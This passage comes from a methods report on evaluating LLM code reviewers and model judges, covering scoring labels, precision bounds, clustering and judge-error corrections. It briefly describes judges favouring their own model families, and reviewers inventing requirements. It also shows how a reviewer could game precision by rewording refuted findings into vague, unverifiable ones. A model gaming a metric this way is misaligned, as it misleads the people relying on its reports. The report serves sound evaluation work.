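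One possible cause is that models prefer a familiar style of writing. Another is that models from one company have learned the same wrong facts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 made the same false claim about the module with the faulty reset, and GPT-5.4 then helped judge both explanations. It might have approved them if it had relied only on its own knowledge of the language, but the judges also had the correct module and the failed simulation. Both explanations were counted as spurious.

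Mahmud's three judges were also among the 12 reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the deciding vote on any dispute about its own explanations, so its score of 113 out of 113 deserves a little caution.

### Judging static-analysis warnings without an answer key

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is a better test of adjudication. Models judged whether warnings from BkCheck, Tencent's own static-analysis tool, were real. BkCheck isn't a language model, so it is less likely than a model reviewer to share the judges' mistakes.

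The dataset has 433 warnings about Tencent's advertising software, of which 105 were real and 328 false. The warnings are for using a null pointer, reading or writing outside the bounds of an array, and dividing by zero. The labels came from Tencent's normal code review. A developer inspected each warning and, if it seemed false, wrote down why. A second reviewer then checked the verdict against the code, but could see the developer's notes, so the two judgments weren't independent. Du and colleagues dropped warnings that the reviewers couldn't resolve and those with missing code, which probably made the task easier for the models than it had been for the reviewers.

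The ranges below cover four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Accuracy | Real bugs kept | False warnings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 40–55% | 62–84% | 26–52% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 50–72% | 59–83% | 43–72% |
| LLM4SA, which adds the surrounding code | 86–92% | 65–86% | 84–96% |
| LLM4PFA, which adds the conditions for reaching the fault | 93–94% | 75–88% | 94–98% |

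With the basic prompt, every model did worse than a judge that called every warning false, which would be right 76% of the time. An older detector called LineVul scored 76% by doing this. LLM4PFA did much better with the same models. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for a program to reach the supposed fault, and a model then checks whether they can all hold at once.

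Tencent expects to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and no version of LLM4PFA did, despite accuracy of 93–94%. It was 93% accurate with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but it dismissed about 26 of the 105 real bugs with GPT-4o and about 13 with Claude Opus 4. That is a big difference for a company worried about missed bugs.

Du and colleagues conclude that such a judge could replace one round of human review, but not all of it. That seems reasonable if a person still checks the warnings the judge dismisses. Some of the researchers had developed LLM4PFA themselves. The four models are now old, so a newer one might reach 90%. But a warning about division by zero is a much narrower claim than most findings from a language model, and the results may not apply to those.

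Du and colleagues also say that a model's explanation cuts the time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to three minutes. This could mean that people understand the warning sooner, or that they check it less carefully.

### Two models and a version of Java

Agreement between models from different companies is more reassuring than agreement within one family, but such models can still make the same mistake. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, describe what looks like an example. They tested review agents on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In one case, a human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support release, meaning a version that vendors maintain for years. Codex, which ran an OpenAI model, and Claude Code both objected that the latest such release was Java 25. Yang, He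 and Zhou call this "two model families converging on the same invented version".

But Java 25 is a real release. It came out on 16 September 2025 and replaced Java 21 as the current long-term support release, according to Azul's *Java 25*. Microsoft (2025) described it as the newest such release that December. The agents ran in 2026, so their claim was true by then. It may have been false when the pull request was open, because the study restored each project to its state at the time of review. In that case the agents mistakenly applied a later fact to an earlier project, but they did not make the fact up.

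Yang and colleagues had checked this example by hand, so it is a useful warning to anyone who judges findings. A model trained before September 2025 would probably have called the claim about Java 25 false, and so would a second model of the same age. Judges need to know the date a finding applies to and be able to look up facts that may have changed. Yang and colleagues turned off web access to keep the agents from finding the answers, which is sensible in a benchmark but would handicap a judge.

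The OpenSSL flaw and the faulty reset, where tests exposed the false claims, are better evidence of shared mistakes. Neither case shows models from different companies fabricating the same claim.

### Testing a judge with fabricated claims

To find out whether a judge can recognise false findings, an experimenter can mix fabricated claims with real ones and see which the judge accepts. Good fabrications are close to the truth. A true claim about the file-opening function is that its `startswith` check lets `/safedir_old/keys.txt` through. Small changes make it false:

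- *Wrong cause*: `os.path.abspath` shortens `/safedir_old` to `/safedir`, so the file gets through.
- *Wrong detail*: the `startswith` check lets `/safe_old/keys.txt` through.
- *Reversed*: the check compares whole directory names, so the function refuses `/safedir_old/keys.txt`.

A judge has to read the code to reject the first two, but it could reject the reversed claim without doing so, because a claim that the code works isn't a defect report.

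Kwon (2026) ran a test of this kind in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*. A small Qwen model judged the findings from several versions of a code-review system and rejected none of the 178 findings from one version. Either the findings were very good or the judge accepted almost anything. The judge did reject every fabrication that Kwon mixed in with the findings, but many were easy to spot because they mentioned names that weren't in the code.

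Kwon therefore altered 12 claims that the judge had previously accepted and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The judge rejected all 12 altered claims, accepted 11 of the unaltered ones, and abstained on the other. Kwon had predicted that it would reject only 40–75% of the altered claims.

The judge's perfect score on 12 fabrications shows that it doesn't accept everything, but it doesn't show much more. A judge that accepts one fabrication in five would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time, since $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$. Only six of Kwon's fabrications claimed a defect, and such a judge would reject all six about 26% of the time. An experimenter would need 59 fabrications, all rejected, to show with 95% confidence that the judge accepts fewer than 5% of them.

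The judge kept 11 of the 12 unaltered claims, but this is even weaker evidence. Those claims appear to come from ones it had already accepted, so keeping them mostly shows that it is consistent. A better evaluation would use claims that people or tests had confirmed, including some the judge had rejected.

The main problem is that a person made the fabrications, and a larger test wouldn't solve that. A judge that easily notices an altered detail may still accept a mistake that language models tend to make, much as Mahmud's reviewers missed more real bugs than mutants. The test should also include false findings, like the one about `..`, that reviewers produced on their own and that a test or an expert later refuted.

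A test can also give away its answers, as Kwon's first version did. Its labels revealed which claims were fabricated, and real and fabricated claims alternated. Kwon threw that version out, gave the claims neutral labels and shuffled them. An altered claim and its original also shouldn't appear in the same batch, since the contradiction would show that one of them is false. Kwon still wrote all the fabrications, using only four files, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the test.

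### How much each safeguard helps

Giving a judge more facts seems to help most. No study here isolates the effect of execution output, because Mahmud gave it to both judges throughout. The closest comparison is at Tencent, where Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 40% with the basic prompt to 93% with LLM4PFA. LLM4PFA supplies facts from static analysis, but it also divides up the reasoning differently, so the facts may not account for all of the improvement.

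Using judges from different families makes disagreements visible. If Mahmud had used only one judge, nobody would have known that 97 of its labels were open to dispute. Agreement proves much less, because two judges can make the same mistake. A second model agreed with Kwon's judge on all 40 claims it rechecked, at least 32 of which the first judge had accepted. If both models had wrongly accepted a claim, it would have counted as a success. Kwon rightly describes the result as agreement rather than verification.

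The case for blinding rests more on common sense than on measured benefits. Mahmud's judges favoured their own model families even without seeing any names. In an earlier check, Kwon replaced labels containing the word "SEED", which marked the easy fabrications, with neutral ones. The judge rejected all 12 fabrications and kept all 35 real claims with either set of labels. However, the fabrications may have been easy enough to spot without the labels, so labels could still matter in a harder test. Hiding names and labels takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing anyway.

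Having a person check only one kind of label saves a lot of work. Mahmud's human check covered 50 explanations instead of 1,309. If the main concern is overstating a reviewer's precision, the person should check the findings that the judge accepted. If missed bugs matter more, the person should check the dismissed findings, which is why Tencent sends dismissed warnings to a second reviewer. To measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, researchers need a random sample of both accepted and dismissed findings. They can then use the results to correct the study's error rate.

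## Scoring findings that are partly right, trivial or impossible to verify

Many findings are neither right nor wrong, although checking a judge's verdicts assumes that each is one or the other. A reviewer may notice a real bug but blame the wrong line, or make a claim that nobody can check with the files at hand. Researchers have to decide how much credit to give such findings, and that decision alone can change the precision they report by 30 percentage points.

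### Nine labels for a finding

The made-up findings below are about the file-opening function, which should refuse any file outside `/safedir`. These are its last three lines:

```python
    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

The check on the `if` line is faulty because it lets `/safedir_old/keys.txt` through.

| Label | Example finding | Reason for the label |
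|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The `if` line compares characters, so `/safedir_old/keys.txt` gets through | Every part is true |
| Right defect, wrong cause | `/safedir_old/keys.txt` gets through because `startswith` ignores everything after an underscore | The file gets through, but `startswith` ignores nothing |
| Right cause, wrong location | The `open` line compares characters, so similar directory names get through | The comparison is on the `if` line |
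| Real but overstated | The check compares characters, so callers can read any file on the machine | The flaw exposes only paths that begin with `/safedir` |
| True but trivial | The `"r"` is redundant | `open` reads by default, and the extra argument does no harm |
| Duplicate | `/safedir2/notes.txt` gets through | This is the confirmed defect with another file name |
| Refuted | `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through | The function refuses this path |
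| Undecided for lack of evidence | The web server passes visitors' paths to this function unchecked | The adjudicator doesn't have the web server's code |
| Undecidable because no requirement exists | A link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file outside it | Nobody has said whether such a file counts as "outside" |

The last two labels need different follow-up. Someone can settle the claim about the web server by reading its code, but only the person who wants the function can settle the claim about links. When a reviewer invents a requirement and rejects a program for breaking it, however, as some of the models tested by Jin and Chen did, the finding can be refuted from the task description.

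Evaluators should merge duplicates before calculating precision. If a reviewer reports 100 findings, 50 of which are confirmed, and then repeats each confirmed finding, its precision rises from 50% to 67% if the repeats count as real and falls to 33% if they count as false. It is best to record trivial findings as true but count them separately, because judges set different thresholds for severity. Readers who care only about serious problems can then subtract them.

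Kwon recommends a shorter set of labels, the four verdicts used by FactReview, a system that checks claims in scientific papers. The verdicts are supported, partially supported, in conflict and inconclusive. A claim is partially supported if it points in the right direction but the evidence is weaker or narrower than the claim. Four verdicts are easier to apply than nine labels, but "inconclusive" doesn't separate missing evidence from a missing requirement.

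### One set of verdicts, five precision figures

Suppose an adjudicator has merged the duplicates and labeled the remaining 100 findings. Fifty are confirmed, 15 are partly right (wrong cause, wrong location or overstated), 20 are refuted and 15 are undecided.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed findings count | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Partly right findings get half credit | 57.5 / 100 | 57.5% |
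| Partly right findings get full credit | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Full credit, and undecided findings are dropped | 65 / 85 | 76% |
| Full credit, and every undecided finding proves real | 80 / 100 | 80% |

If ten of the confirmed findings were trivial, only 40% of the findings would be both fully correct and worth fixing.

Giving half credit is arbitrary, and 57.5% isn't the share of findings that have any particular property. The choice of credit can change precision much more in real data. When Zhang and colleagues had experts check 150 bot comments, the experts called 80 only partially accurate. Precision on that sample is 24% with no credit for those 80, 51% with half credit and 77% with full credit.

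The scoring rule can also change which reviewer looks better. For example, a second reviewer might have 60 confirmed findings, none partly right, 30 refuted and 10 undecided. It would score higher than the first, 60% to 50%, if only confirmed findings counted, but lower, 60% to 65%, if partly right findings got full credit.

The best solution is to publish the four counts, then give lower and upper bounds on precision under a stated rule for partly right findings. The reviewer's precision is between 65% and 80% if those findings get full credit, and between 50% and 65% if they get none. Readers can calculate other figures from the counts.

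Dropping undecided findings is the most dangerous of the five rules because it rewards vagueness. A reviewer could replace an easily refuted finding, such as "`/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through", with "Path handling may be unsafe in some environments", which is nearly impossible to refute and no more useful. If the reviewer reworded ten of its 20 refuted findings this way, they would become undecided, and its precision with undecided findings dropped would rise from 76% to 87%, or to 100% if it reworded all 20.

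Reporting both bounds avoids rewarding these rewordings. After the first ten, the lower bound is still 65%, while the upper bound rises from 80% to 90%. The wider gap shows that more findings are impossible to check.

Kwon similarly points out that a reviewing system's error rate covers only the findings it reports, so discarding a wrong finding lowers the rate without making the system any better at finding bugs. Two systems with the same error rate may have discarded very different numbers of real defects.

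In Kwon's results, a tool called octo returned 94 findings. Kwon's model judge called 86 real, one false and seven unverifiable. Dropping the seven gives a precision of 98.9%. Keeping them gives a lower bound of 91.5% if all seven are false and an upper bound of 98.9% if all are real. All seven concerned something outside the file under review, such as missing tests or a module that supposedly didn't exist. A judge with access to the whole project might have settled most of them.

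### Scoring a finding claim by claim

A typical finding makes up to four claims: where the problem is (*place*), why it happens (*mechanism*), what harm it does (*consequence*) and how to fix it (*remedy*). An adjudicator can judge each one separately. This shows what a reviewer tends to get wrong, which a single "partly right" label doesn't. Here are two made-up findings about the file-opening function:

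- **Comparison finding:** "The `open` line compares characters, so callers can read any file on the machine. Compare whole directory names instead."
- **Dot-dot finding:** "The `if` line doesn't allow for `..` in a path, so callers can open files outside `/safedir`."

| Claim | Comparison finding | Dot-dot finding |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Wrong (0) | Right (1) |
| Mechanism | Right (1) | False (0) |
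| Consequence | Overstated (0.5) | Right (1) |
| Remedy | Right (1) | None given |
| Average | 62.5% | 67% |

The averages rank the findings in the wrong order. Given the comparison finding, a developer will see within seconds that the comparison is two lines higher and fix the bug. A developer who believes the dot-dot finding will add code to handle `..`, which the function already handles, and leave the bug in place.

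The four scores shouldn't be averaged when one false claim makes the others useless. One way to check is to cross out the false claim and see what remains. Without its mechanism, all that remains of the dot-dot finding is the claim that callers can somehow get past the `if` line. That happens to be true, but it helps a developer very little, so it's better to call the finding refuted than 67% right.

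A finding can be useful even if it explains the bug incorrectly. The finding about underscores in the table of labels is wrong about `startswith`, but it names a file that gets through. Without the explanation, it is still a good bug report, because a developer can try the file name and look for the real cause.

A wrong location is usually the least serious error in a finding, and software can often correct it. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewing tool that works out line numbers itself instead of relying on the model. The model quotes the code it flags, and the tool searches for the quotation in the changed lines and then in the whole file. If neither search succeeds, a model tries to extract a better quotation. A wrong location is more serious in a long file where the same pattern appears many times, because the developer may change the wrong instance.

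A reviewer can diagnose a real problem and propose the wrong fix, so the fix needs a separate score, as in Bianchi and colleagues' study. Exaggerating a problem's consequences lowers the finding's severity. But if the claimed consequence is false and was the only reason to call the behaviour a defect, the finding is wrong.

### Three scoring schemes in use

Raters in the CriticGPT study rated each critique separately for bugs caught, nitpicks and fake problems, and also scored how helpful it was overall. Their instructions were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each rater had to decide how much a fake problem should weigh against a real bug.

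These ratings apply to a whole critique, so they can't be used to calculate the share of findings that are false. They also make longer critiques look worse even when the individual comments are equally reliable. If each comment has a 10% chance of describing a fake problem, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a critique with four has a 34% chance.

McAleese and colleagues mostly used the ratings to compare critics. Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, and the researchers counted how often one critic's critiques scored higher than another's. They preferred this method because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many tasks. "I'm unsure" is the midpoint of the rating scale, so a critique with that rating ranks between one that definitely contains a fake problem and one that definitely doesn't. This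 is enough to rank critics, but calculating precision would still require counting the unsure answers separately.

CodeReviewBench uses a much simpler rule. It gives full credit for a partial match and none for a suggestion without a matching fix. If developers acted on all 65 confirmed and partly right findings in the earlier example and on nothing else, the reviewer would score 65%. The 15 undecided findings would count as false, although nobody had refuted them.

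Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, keep known bugs apart from everything else a reviewer reports. They started from bug fixes in SWE-bench and used each project's version history to trace the faulty lines to the pull request that introduced them. A reviewer sees that pull request, which has one known bug. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then puts each finding into one of three classes:

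- A *bug hit* identifies the known bug or relates directly to it.
- A *valid suggestion* is sound and significant but concerns something else, such as speed, style or an unusual input.
- *Noise* is false, irrelevant or insignificant.

The benchmark has two main ratios for a reviewer's findings:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{bug hits}}{\text{all findings}} \qquad \text{usefulness rate} = \frac{\text{bug hits} + \text{valid suggestions}}{\text{all findings}}$$

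The table shows the results on 174 pull requests that the researchers checked by hand. The single-pass reviewers read each change once, while the Reflexion reviewers also went back over their own reviews to look for missed bugs. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Precision | Usefulness rate | Noise findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | 3.6% | 83.6% | About 220 |
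| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 | 5.1% | 66.1% | About 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 32 | 3.5% | 74.3% | About 230 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 | 3.2% | 47.7% | About 790 |

The same findings from single-pass GPT-5.2 have a precision of 3.6% and a usefulness rate of 83.6%. The precision is so low mainly because of how the benchmark defines it. The reviewer returned about 1,320 findings on pull requests with 174 known bugs, so even if it had found every bug once, its precision would have been only 13%.

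The usefulness rate is a more sensible measure of the whole review, but it depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of whether more than a thousand other findings were sound. For GPT-5.2, precision is higher with Reflexion, but usefulness is higher with the single pass. Reflexion found ten more known bugs but also produced about 160 more noise findings, and whether the extra noise is acceptable depends on how serious those bugs are.

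Pereira and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the useful findings by the noise. It adds no information beyond the usefulness rate, because it equals that rate divided by one minus the rate. For single-pass GPT-5.2, the ratio is 0.836 / 0.164, or about 5.1.

The three classes are convenient but lose some of the distinctions between the nine labels. A partly right finding can count as a full bug hit. A true but trivial finding may count as noise, along with invented bugs, so the share of noise is not a false-positive rate. Undecided findings have no class, so the judge has to call an unverifiable claim either valid or noise.

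### Who has to prove an unverifiable finding?

Some reviewing tools have to decide what to do with an unverifiable finding before any developer sees it. Open Code Review, an open-source tool from Alibaba, keeps such findings. It uses a language model to choose which findings to delete, and according to Kwon, the prompt for this filter includes the rule "Unverifiable is not incorrect". The reason given in the prompt is that a wrong comment wastes only a few seconds of a developer's time, whereas deleting a correct one loses a real finding without anyone noticing. The prompt also protects findings on certain topics, including memory safety and concurrency, from deletion.

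*OpenCodeReview* describes a tool whose filter deletes a reviewer's finding only if the code changes contradict it. This rule makes sense because the reviewer can search the whole project, while the filter gets only the changes to one file and the findings about them. The filter keeps a claim about another file because the reviewer may have read that file. If the tool can't parse the filter's answer, it keeps every finding.

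The paper says that such a filter can only reduce false positives. It can't increase their number, but precision would still fall if it deleted mostly correct findings. Kwon read the tool's code and found that it keeps no list or count of deleted findings, so users can't check whether this happens.

The paper's evaluation uses almost the opposite rule. It tests the tool on AACR-Bench, a set of 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-checked comments. A finding counts as correct only if it raises the same concern as a listed comment at the same location, so a finding that the filter keeps because nobody can disprove it will usually count as an error. The tool's precision ranged from 25% to 38%, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 16% for Claude Code. These figures compare whole products, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

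The first reason to make the reviewer prove its findings is that checking them takes time. *OpenCodeReview* itself says that invented findings erode trust and that vetting them can cancel out the savings from automated review. A few seconds is also a very optimistic estimate, given how long Kim and colleagues' experts and curl's maintainers needed.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If checking a finding costs $c$ and missing a real defect costs $L$, a finding with probability $q$ of being real is worth checking when

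$$q > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a missed defect creates ten hours of work. A ten-second check is then worthwhile even if only one finding in 3,600 is real. A ten-minute check is worthwhile if at least one in 60 is real, and a five-hour check if at least one in two is. The filter's rule is therefore reasonable for short comments on a small code change, but much less so for security reports sent to volunteers. GitHub's requirement for a working demonstration moves most of the work to the sender, though some real vulnerabilities will then go unreported.

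OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, so that users could focus on critical issues.

An unverifiable finding that is kept should be counted as undecided rather than correct, so it raises the upper bound on precision but not the lower one. The reviewer can still be held responsible for explaining how to check it. Kwon's system attaches to each finding an observation that would prove it wrong, and records whether the file under review is enough to look for that observation. For the claim that the web server passes paths unchecked, the observation would be code in the web server that checks them. It is unclear what observation would disprove the warning that path handling "may be unsafe in some environments",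 so a study could reasonably count that warning against the reviewer.

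## From judged findings to an error rate with a margin

Even when the scoring rules are clear, a published precision figure usually comes from a sample of findings, judged by adjudicators who make mistakes. The margin of error covers only random variation from sampling. Wrong verdicts and unrepresentative samples need separate corrections.

### Sampling findings and calculating a simple margin

The simplest sample gives every finding the same chance of selection. If a share $p$ of the $n$ sampled findings are real, and the findings are independent of each other, the 95% margin is

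$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The experts in Bianchi and colleagues' study confirmed 263 of 316 reported mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The margin is 4.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 87%. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. At a precision of 80%, a margin of 5 points requires 246 findings, and halving the margin requires four times as many.

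The formula is unreliable for error rates near 0% and 100%. The model judge in Kwon's study rejected none of the 178 findings from one version of the system, so the formula gives an error rate of 0% with no margin. A better calculation allows an error rate of up to about 2.1%. Kwon declines to call even that an upper bound, because the calculation assumes the findings are independent and the judge reached a verdict on all of them.

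Researchers sometimes sample one group at a higher rate than another. Suppose a model judge accepts 800 of 1,000 findings and dismisses 200, and people check 100 from each group. They judge 86 of the accepted findings and 18 of the dismissed ones to be real. Pooling the two samples gives a precision of 52%, which is too low because dismissed findings make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all findings. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 72%.

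### Findings from the same paper

The 316 reported mistakes came from only 60 papers. Findings from one paper tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a text extraction, a topic and a judge. If the extraction drops a symbol throughout a paper, it can cause several false alarms at once. The *design effect* estimates how much this matters:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of findings per paper and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on findings from the same paper. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

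With 316 findings in 60 papers, $m$ is about 5.3. An illustrative correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 1.85 and raises the margin from 4.1 to 5.6 points, the same margin as for about 170 independent findings. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 7.3 points. The formula assumes that papers have similar numbers of findings, so it understates the margin if a few papers supply most of the findings.

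Spreading the sample over more papers narrows the margin. With the same correlation of 0.2, two findings from each of 158 papers would give a margin of 4.5 points, but somebody would have to read 98 more papers.

The *bootstrap* doesn't require guessing the correlation. Kim and colleagues drew papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated each result. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the answers. The range for the share of GPT-5.2's criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported was 52.3% to 67.4%. Treating every verdict as independent gives a range of 54.0% to 63.1%. Across the study's five groups of reviewers, the intervals from resampling papers were 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide as those that treated verdicts as independent. The widths differ partly because of clustering and partly because the two methods weight the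 papers differently.

That weighting can change the estimate. For the lowest-rated human reviewers, the share was 36.2% when every paper counted equally and 29.3% when every criticism counted equally. Researchers should state which weighting they used, because the first figure describes an average paper and the second an average criticism.

### Eight files, three runs each

Kwon's preprint shows how much clustering can change a conclusion. Four reviewing setups each reviewed eight code files three times, for a total of 24 reviews per setup. Each file contained a planted defect. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two setups were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

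| Comparison | Reviews that found the defect | p-value with 24 independent reviews | p-value with eight files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, each model working alone, against one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes, with the models' lists shared, against the tool octo | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Both differences look significant if the reviews are treated as independent, but neither does if the file is the unit of analysis. The three runs on each file added little information, because in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and setup they either all found the defect or all missed it.

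The two setups in the first row tied on three files, and the one with two passes did better on the other five. If neither setup were better overall, each would be equally likely to do better on each of those five files, so the chance of the same setup doing better on all five is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. Six wins and no losses would have been significant.

Luck in the first pass explains much of the apparent gain. The two setups with a second pass had identical stored prompts for their first pass, yet in that pass one found the defect in 15 reviews and the other in 20. The setup that found 20 finished with 22, so its second pass added only two. It led the one-pass setup by eight reviews, and six of those came from its first pass.

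A second pass may still help, because eight files are too few to detect a moderate benefit. Kwon calculates that if a setup truly won on half of the files and lost on none, an experiment would need 15 files for an 80% chance of a significant result. Running the same eight files more times wouldn't solve this. Kwon also made four such comparisons, and a standard correction for that raises both of the original p-values to 0.068, even without accounting for clustering.

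### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake. Rogan and Gladen dealt with this problem in a 1978 paper on disease screening, *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Let $\theta$ be the true share of findings that are real and $a$ the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a fraction $s$ of the real findings (its *sensitivity*) and rejects a fraction $c$ of the false ones (its *specificity*). The accepted findings are a mixture of real and false ones, and rearranging gives the true share:

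$$a = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{a+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose a judge calls 80% of findings real, recognises 95% of the real ones and rejects 60% of the false ones. The corrected share of real findings is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. To check this, take 1,000 findings, of which 727 are real. The judge accepts 691 of the real findings and 109 of the 273 false ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

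A lenient judge also makes reviewers look more alike than they are. With these error rates, a reviewer with a true precision of 50% would score 67.5% and one with a true precision of 90% would score 89.5%, so a 40-point gap would look like a 22-point gap.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose the 95% comes from 100 findings known to be real, the 60% from 50 known to be false, and the 80% from 1,000 judged findings. The paper's basic variance formula then gives a margin of about 10 points on the corrected 73%, compared with a simple margin of 2.5 points on the raw 80%. Even if the judge assessed a million findings, the margin would still be about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 150 findings used to test the judge.

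The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100%, because the judge's verdicts then carry almost no information about whether a finding is real, and the denominator is close to zero. It can also give impossible results. In the example, an acceptance rate below 40% would give a negative precision, and one above 95% would give a precision over 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, reports negative corrected rates in three of four cases for one catalogue, where specificity was estimated from three labels.

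A third failure, which is harder to notice, is that the judge's error rates may differ between reviewers, since some reviewers make more convincing mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of real findings changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity added up to 138% on answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 109% on answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. A study that compares reviewers should therefore test the judge separately on each reviewer's findings.

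### Learning the error rates of several judges

Sometimes several judges assess the same findings and nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and each judge's error rates together. Their example was several clinicians recording different answers from the same patient.

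The method starts with a rough guess, such as the majority verdict on each finding. It estimates each judge's error rates as if the guess were right, then uses those rates to calculate how likely each finding is to be real. It refines the error rates using these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all findings are real. Judges A and B each accept 95% of real findings and 60% of false ones, and judge C accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones. If A and B accept a finding and C rejects it, the probability that it is real is

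$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.90} \approx 22\%$$

The model assumes that each finding has one right answer, that each judge's error rates are the same for every finding, and that judges make their mistakes independently. There must also be some reason to think the judges do better than chance, because otherwise swapping "real" and "false" would fit the data equally well. With two judges, there are more unknowns than the verdicts can determine. With three, the verdicts are just enough to determine the unknowns, but they provide no extra information for testing the assumptions.

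Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for language models. The agents in Agarwal's search unanimously endorsed a flaw that OpenSSL didn't have, and this method would have counted their agreement as evidence of their accuracy. Medical researchers use similar "latent class" models, which Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compare with other ways of evaluating a test when no error-free reference exists. When the disagreement is about what a requirement means, there may be no single right answer for the method to recover.

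### Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses people to measure how far a model judge's average is off, without assuming that the judge is any good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the model's verdicts on a large set. They then subtract the model's average error on a small set that people have labeled:

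$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{large}} - (\bar f_{\text{small}} - \bar Y_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar f$ is the share of findings the judge model accepts and $\bar Y$ is the share people accept. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 5,000 findings. People check 200 other findings drawn at random from the same source and call 146 real. The judge accepts 160 of those 200, of which 139 are real and 21 are false. It therefore overstates precision by 14 in 200, or 7 points, and subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate of 73%.

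The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $n$ and $N$ are the sizes of the small and large sets, $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its verdicts. In the example, the margin is 5.2 points, compared with 6.2 for the 200 human verdicts alone. The 5,000 model verdicts were worth only about 80 more human ones. If the judge were wrong about just 2% of findings, the margin would fall to about 2.3 points.

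With a poor judge, the original method can give a wider margin than the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) gives less weight to the model's verdicts when they are less informative, which would cut the margin in the example to about 4.9 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat model verdicts as human ones will plan for too few labels.

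The method assumes that the human verdicts are right, that both sets come from the same population, and that nobody developed the judge on the small set. A researcher who adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 human verdicts will underestimate its errors on the other 5,000.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two sets differ, for instance if the small set has a larger share of real findings. But *PPI++* did better in Fiedler's simulations at comparing models when the judge's error rates differed from model to model. For a study of reviewers, it is safer to have people check a fresh random sample of each reviewer's findings and use prediction-powered inference.

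### Misses that nobody looks for

Judging only the issues a reviewer flagged is enough to estimate precision, but not recall. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*, which occurs when only patients with a positive result get the follow-up test that shows whether they have the disease.

Suppose a reviewer flags 200 of 1,000 modules, and experts confirm that 150 of those are buggy. Precision by module is 75%. If 2% of the 800 unflagged modules are buggy, the reviewer missed 16 and its recall is 90%, but if 20% are buggy, it missed 160 and its recall is 48%. The experts can't tell these cases apart by checking only the flagged modules.

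The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged modules. If five of 100 are buggy, the estimate is 40 missed modules and a recall of 79%. The 95% interval for recall is wide, roughly 62% to 92%, because the estimate is based on only five buggy modules. The experts may also miss some bugs, since nobody has pointed them out.

### Re-examining only the disputes

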